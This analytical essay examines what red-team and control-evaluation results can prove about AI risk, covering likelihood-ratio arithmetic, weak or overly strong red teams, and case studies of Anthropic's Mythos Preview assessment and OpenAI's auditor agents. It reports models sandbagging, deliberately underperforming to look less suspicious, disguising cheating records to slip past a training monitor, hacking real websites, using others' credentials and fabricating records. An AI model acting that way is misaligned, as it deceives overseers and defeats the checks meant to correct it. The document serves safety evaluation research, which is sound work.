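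### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur's formula for weighing a failed campaign, from a preprint of July 2026, is a general version of this calculation. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure finds harm when the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm when the system is acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

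The further Λ is below 1, the more the result is worth. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the result is worth nothing. In the example above, q₀ was zero, so Λ was 0.2 for the stronger red team and 0.7 for the weaker one.

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. A clean run of 520 prompts, meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, provides only 0.38 bits. A single failed campaign by a red team with a q₁ of 90 per cent and a q₀ of 10 per cent provides 3.17 bits, as much as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts. A failed campaign by the stronger red team in the earlier example provides 2.3 bits, and one by the weaker team provides 0.5 bits.

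How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad its mistakes would be. In Kaur's example, deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so the developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. From a 30 per cent prior, and with q₀ at zero, one campaign can meet that threshold only if the red team would find a working attack at least 97.7 per cent of the time. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 127 separate campaigns with planted weaknesses and no misses. Nobody is likely to run that many to check one red team, so the developer would have to argue for much of that reliability instead of measuring it.

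Kaur's calculation assumes that there are just two possibilities, each with a fixed rate, and that the trials are independent. Kaur made up the rates of 90 and 10 per cent to show how the formula behaves. Estimating q₀ is especially hard, because testers would need a system they already know to be acceptable. They can guess high to be safe, since a higher q₀ makes a clean result count for less.

Sandbagging is a more serious problem for control evaluations. The testers measure q₁ on a reference model that does its best. If the real model recognises the test and holds back, the same procedure is less likely to find harm, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Ten clean results could also provide little more evidence than one. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, every result reflects that one choice.

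### When nobody notices that the red team was weak

Redwood's researchers list three ways control could fail, and consider the worst to be an evaluation that wrongly endorses inadequate safeguards. A weak red team causes this failure if nobody notices that it is weak. The developer believes the risk is below 1 per cent when it could be anything, and may give the model more access or spend less on other protections than it would have without a test.

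Successful attacks are still proof of weakness, even if the rest of the red team's work was poor. Kaur calculates that if a procedure would wrongly report a harmful ability in one case out of 100, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. So the developer should keep the repairs it made in response to those attacks, even after it stops trusting the overall pass.

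Whether a weak red team can still rank safeguards correctly depends on why it is weak. If it was short of time or skill, it probably did worse against everything, and the safeguards that gave it the most trouble may well be the best. If it lacked a particular method, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a red team might succeed 2 per cent of the time against safeguard set A and 6 per cent against set B, while a model that knows a further method succeeds 30 per cent of the time against A and 8 per cent against B. The developer would choose A, which is much worse. Rankings are also less reliable among strong safeguards, where Wallace and colleagues found that a weaker attacker tends to fall behind. If the red team never succeeds against either set, it cannot rank them.

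### When everyone knows that the red team is too weak

A developer that knows its red team is not competitive is in a much better position than one that wrongly believes it is, although their test results may be the same, because it will not claim an upper limit that it cannot support. Redwood's researchers count a known shortfall as a minor failure, since it mainly leads to wasted research or a switch to assumptions so conservative that few safeguards would pass.

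Balesni and colleagues say that a weaker red team's failure would not be strong evidence. It can still be weak evidence. If tests with planted weaknesses show that a team finds about 30 per cent of working attacks, its failure to find one lowers the probability that a working attack exists from a prior of 30 per cent to 23 per cent. That would not justify a deployment with catastrophic stakes, but it might help a developer decide which safeguards to work on next.

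The successes also set a minimum standard. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that security measures must at least guard against the abilities a model has shown, and that developers cannot know how much further they need to go. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think evaluations using current methods cannot establish upper limits on a model's abilities. Their argument is about autonomous systems using abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, which is the first step of the chain behind a risk bound.

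A developer who wants an upper limit needs evidence that doesn't depend on a competitive red team. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors" and suggests that, in tests of dangerous abilities, developers look for a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can do only a much easier version, whatever the testers missed would have to improve its performance greatly before it became dangerous. This argument depends on the model having tried to do the tasks. It is also most convincing for models that are still far from being able to do harm, which are the models for which a developer least needs a control evaluation.

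### When the red team is stronger than any real model

An overly strong red team makes a pass more convincing and a failure less so. Suppose a red team finds a working attack whenever the real model could, but its extra knowledge also lets it beat 60 per cent of the safeguards that would have stopped the model. A pass then means that the model cannot beat the safeguards. With the usual 30 per cent prior, a failure raises the chance that the model can beat them to only about 42 per cent, so about 58 per cent of the safeguards that this red team rejects would have stopped the model.

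Redwood's researchers regard this as a moderate failure. Rejecting good safeguards does harm, but usually less than a catastrophe following a false pass, and Kaur's ratio of 100 to 1 would justify accepting quite a lot of that harm.

A successful attack still proves that the safeguards have a weakness, though perhaps only an attacker with the red team's advantages could exploit it. The red team's results can again rank safeguards in the wrong order. Suppose a fully informed red team succeeds 20 per cent of the time against safeguards A and 5 per cent against safeguards B, while a real model without the inside information would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time against A and 2 per cent against B. B looks four times as good as A in the test but is twenty times as bad against the real model. A developer that suspects this can rerun the comparison with fewer affordances for the red team, but it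 should use the new result only to help choose between safeguards and still base its risk bound on the original test.

### How long a bound lasts

Even a well-founded bound applies only to the model the evaluators tested, so Redwood's researchers would repeat the evaluation each time effective training compute quadruples. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computing power. If it grew tenfold a year, a new evaluation would be due about every seven months.

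The researchers suggest two ways to check that an evaluation allows for growth in capabilities before the next one. Evaluators can confirm that the attack policy does not come close to getting past the safeguards, or that it still fails when given some additional affordances.

The margin needed between the measured risk and the acceptable risk depends on how quickly attacks improve. Suppose an evaluation puts an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the risk, the developer accepts up to 1 per cent, and the next evaluation is due when effective compute has quadrupled. If a quadrupling triples a scheming model's success rate, the risk reaches 0.9 per cent by the next evaluation. If a quadrupling makes the model ten times as successful, the risk passes 1 per cent soon after effective compute has doubled, and the developer relies on a bound that no longer holds for the rest of the interval.

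Redwood's researchers recommend frequent, low-effort tests to catch such surprises, for example one after every 25 per cent increase in effective compute, or about six per quadrupling. The tests need only correlate with danger well enough to show an unexpected jump. This works only if progress is smooth enough that nothing important changes between two tests, and if developers know accurately how much training has taken place. The researchers warn that a scheming model might try to mislead its developers about the amount of training.

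Barnett and Thiergart doubt that milder abilities will appear long enough before dangerous ones to serve as a warning, as companies often hope. The gap may be smaller than evaluators expect, or a single underlying improvement may produce both at once. They also worry that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that human evaluators struggle to keep up. The first objection applies less to Redwood's low-effort tests, which are designed to detect any unusual jump and don't depend on abilities arriving in a particular order. They would still miss a sudden change in a narrow skill that they don't reflect.

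A model can also become more dangerous without further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. Developers who repeat the evaluation only after further training would miss such a change, so they also need to repeat it when they give a model new tools or a new way of working.

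Barnett and Thiergart add that testing a finished model may be too late, because a powerful misaligned model could cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The scheduled evaluations would also have to happen during training, which Redwood's researchers propose too.

Repeating the test on a new model updates r but not necessarily c. Suppose a developer was 95 per cent confident that its red team could match last year's model, but is only 80 per cent confident that the same team can match this year's. If the new evaluation again gives an r of 1 per cent, the worst-case limit rises from 6 to 20.8 per cent, even though the safeguards, the red team and the test results have not changed.

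## What developers and institutes conclude from red-team results

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, its assessment of the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which its staff already used heavily. The update shows how far current practice follows the full argument, because in it Anthropic describes its red-teaming, admits many gaps in it and still judges the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable significant harm to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

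Anthropic bases its verdict on estimates of whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether an attempt would succeed despite the safeguards. These correspond roughly to the last two factors in Balesni and colleagues' formula. A control evaluation would assume that the model makes the attempt and measure only whether it succeeds. Anthropic considers six routes to harm, such as undermining safety research or copying the model to an outside server, and rates each factor that makes a route less dangerous. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is "strong".

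Anthropic indicates how much harm it has in mind, for example an action that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it gives no probability. Readers therefore can't compare "very low" with a limit of 1 per cent, or tell how much higher the risk was than for earlier models. The omission is defensible, since Balesni and colleagues thought any such figure would very likely be miscalibrated.

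### A red team that won

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the main system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The tester's best strategy almost always escaped detection, but the monitor caught nearly all the attacks that a model wrote after being given varying amounts of detail about it.

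The monitor would have failed a strict control evaluation because its R(red) was close to 100 per cent, although a real attack would also have to get past the other safeguards. Anthropic still expects its monitoring to produce evidence of seriously harmful activity on most of the six routes. It argues that Mythos Preview would be a much worse attacker than the red team, because the model does not know the vulnerabilities and gets no feedback that would help it improve an attack.

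Red-team competitiveness is plausible in this case, but R(red) is so high that R(model) ≤ R(red) gives no useful upper bound on R(model). Anthropic therefore has to show how far the model falls short of the red team, and for that it relies on what the model doesn't know.

Part of its evidence is that neither Mythos Preview nor a version trained to refuse less mentioned the known vulnerabilities when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses. But as Redwood's researchers warned about such tests, a scheming model can feign ignorance of the few facts that matter.

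Anthropic acknowledges that these protections rely to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", which Kerckhoffs advised against. It left the details out of the public version so that they would not appear in search results or future training data. It also accepts that the protections would work less well if a skilled person, or an earlier Claude model with the relevant information, had planted instructions in the training data, but it considers this very unlikely.

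A second exercise shows how much the result can depend on the red team's affordances. Anthropic had Mythos Preview disguise records of cheating during training, to test whether the training monitor would still raise a serious alert. The monitor was robust when the model had one try at each record, but when the model had up to 50 tries with feedback, about 40 per cent of the tested kinds of cheating fell below the alert level.

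Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they would get no such feedback. That is a reasonable ground for excluding an affordance, as long as the developer can keep such training from happening. In a related case, Anthropic meant to keep the model's written reasoning out of the reward calculation, but a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes.

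Some parts of the process had little or no adversarial testing. Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise among a day's real traffic, and its filtering system flagged four of them. With so few cases, the system could miss up to 66 per cent of similar transcripts, at 95 per cent confidence. The company did not test the whole pipeline on transcripts from an attacker trying to defeat it. It also did not evaluate how well its staff investigate alerts, although catching a model counts as a success for the safeguards only if the developer then responds effectively.

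### How many attempts the model would make

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitoring more than one chance to catch it. In its calculation, the model decides independently whether to attack on each of n good opportunities, and does so at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, which is 1/n. The chance of exactly one attack is then

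(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

which approaches 37 per cent as n grows. In the other 63 per cent of cases, the model attacks either never or at least twice.

For large n, that 63 per cent consists of 37 per cent of cases in which the model attacks exactly once and 26 per cent in which it attacks at least twice. At this rate, 58 per cent of the cases with any attack involve only one, so the calculation does not support Anthropic's claim. The claim is sounder for a model that attacks more often. If the model averages five attacks, that share falls to about 3 per cent.

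Mythos Preview did poorly when asked to act at a set low rate, which gives Anthropic some evidence that the model could not deliberately keep its attacks rare. But a scheming model could instead wait for an unusually good opportunity. In tests, Mythos Preview could not reliably pick its best opportunities, though Anthropic concedes that these tests do not closely match the six routes to harm.

### Tests of concealment without task-specific training

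Both of Anthropic's estimates depend on how well the model can hide what it is doing. A model that was good at this could behave well throughout an alignment assessment and later evade the monitoring. Anthropic therefore tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task unnoticed. In one test, it succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

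The company tried to raise this figure by improving the prompt and also tested a variant trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither did significantly better. It could not rule out sandbagging because it did not train the model on the concealment tasks themselves. It decided against this because it thought that directly training a model to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at concealment. It thinks it would be more informative to train hidden information, such as a secret goal, into the model and see whether the model reveals it in realistic work.

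The concern about overtraining is fair, but leaving out the training risks underestimating the model's capability, which is the error that can lead to a false pass. The tests may also underestimate the model because the secret task appears in its instructions, which Anthropic suspects makes the task harder to hide than a goal the model already had.

Anthropic says the lack of task-specific training is one limit on its confidence. It is still moderately confident that its monitoring would detect the actions most of the routes require, and that the model could not have hidden bad intentions throughout the alignment assessment.

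Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely, partly because scores on the secret-task tests have changed plausibly from one model generation to the next. It doubts that Mythos Preview could have matched such a trend on purpose. Two other tests fit this argument less well, because the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better on them than Mythos Preview. In one run of a separate test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

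Sandbagging is also a problem when a developer uses a model to attack its own containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company has pre-release models try to escape from the software that isolates them. Each escape shows staff a weakness they can fix, but they can take reassurance from a failure to escape only if the model tried.

### The verdict in August

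Four months after the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company's individual claims implied a very low risk for the routes it had covered, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, in which a risk estimate is raised to account for doubt about the argument behind it, though Anthropic made it in words rather than numbers.

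The first claim in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The company had relied on similar claims before. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate claim that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic conceded that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too. thezvi notes that it is hard to be sure a model lacks abilities whose purpose is to stay hidden. He has doubts about the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now.

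If many claims share a premise, combining their protections as if they were independent makes the risk look too low. For example, if the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and the monitoring each cut the risk to a tenth of its original level, together they would cut it to 1 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that the model is good enough at concealment to defeat both would raise the upper limit on the risk to about 6 per cent, as would a 5 per cent doubt about a red team.

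Much of Anthropic's argument also depends on noticing misbehaviour when it happens, but three incidents in which its models hacked real websites are evidence that it may not. Anthropic explains that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. thezvi objects that the company did not notice the incidents until it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. If staff can miss such behaviour when the model is not known to be hiding it, a lack of warning signs is weaker evidence about a model that is hiding it.

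He also questions the list of eight threats around which Anthropic built its August assessment. If a developer has already prepared for every threat on the list, he argues, showing that those threats are under control reveals little about one nobody expected. The list would be better evidence if it worked like a held-out test set. The same problem applies to safeguards that developers have repaired in response to one red team's attacks.

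Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with transcripts from outside the incident period and permission for employees to share confidential information. This access partly answers the objection that outsiders know too little about a developer to be useful, although METR's task is to investigate past behaviour, not to attack the safeguards.

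### OpenAI's auditor agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three kinds of evidence, the first of which is fixed tests for known failures, such as circumventing restrictions or misleading users. These tests allow comparisons between models, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised its researchers, who might have expected better behaviour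 in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even though the rates in tests and real use differed.

The second kind of evidence comes from observing training and internal use. This avoids artificial tasks, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them. Safeguards that block an action also prevent OpenAI from seeing what the model would have done next.

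OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents can change the task and its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. So far they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating lost records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses these failures to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain them, and plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

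The auditors look for situations in which the model chooses to do harm, whereas a red team in a control evaluation makes the model attack. A scheming model that recognises an auditor's situation as artificial can behave well, and the safeguards then face no attack. An audit that finds nothing therefore gives an upper limit on risk only if its situations are at least as tempting and believable as those the model would meet in real use.

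OpenAI could measure part of this by planting faults in models and reporting how often the auditors find them, but the post gives no such rate. Anthropic has run four such exercises on its own auditing methods, and in the most recent one the audit missed the planted fault.

Red-teaming has also influenced OpenAI's decisions about training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", which doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. According to OpenAI, many other projects stayed paused until they met a new security standard. Red-teaming is well suited to this use because the weaknesses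 it finds are real even if the red team is not competitive.

### Explicit safety cases

In his essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris doubted that companies would make clear safety cases, and noted that all of them considered it too burdensome to be as conservative as he had proposed. Anthropic has since adopted at least the form of a safety case. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about sabotage as a series of numbered claims. OpenAI's post on measuring alignment mentions safety cases but does not present one.

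The documents also cover models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's April assessment is mainly about risks from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in some cases extends risk assessments to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

Outside review has been less consistent. For its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and made further edits in response to the reviews. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

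Shlegeris's forecast about the leading companies set a higher standard than a structured argument, namely clear evidence that catastrophic risk stays below 1 per cent a year. Neither Anthropic's April assessment nor OpenAI's post on measuring alignment offers such evidence.

To get a risk bound for Mythos Preview from a control evaluation, Anthropic would have had to train a copy of the model to carry out the best available strategy against all the safeguards together. It would also have had to measure how often the copy succeeded and explain why the model could not have devised a better strategy. The METR tester's best strategy almost always got past the monitor, so the result would have depended largely on the safeguards that block harmful actions directly. Anthropic says it did not design its current ones specifically for the six routes, so they might well have failed to meet a limit of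 1 per cent. The company would then have had to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model's use, unless it relied on arguments about the model's goals and knowledge.
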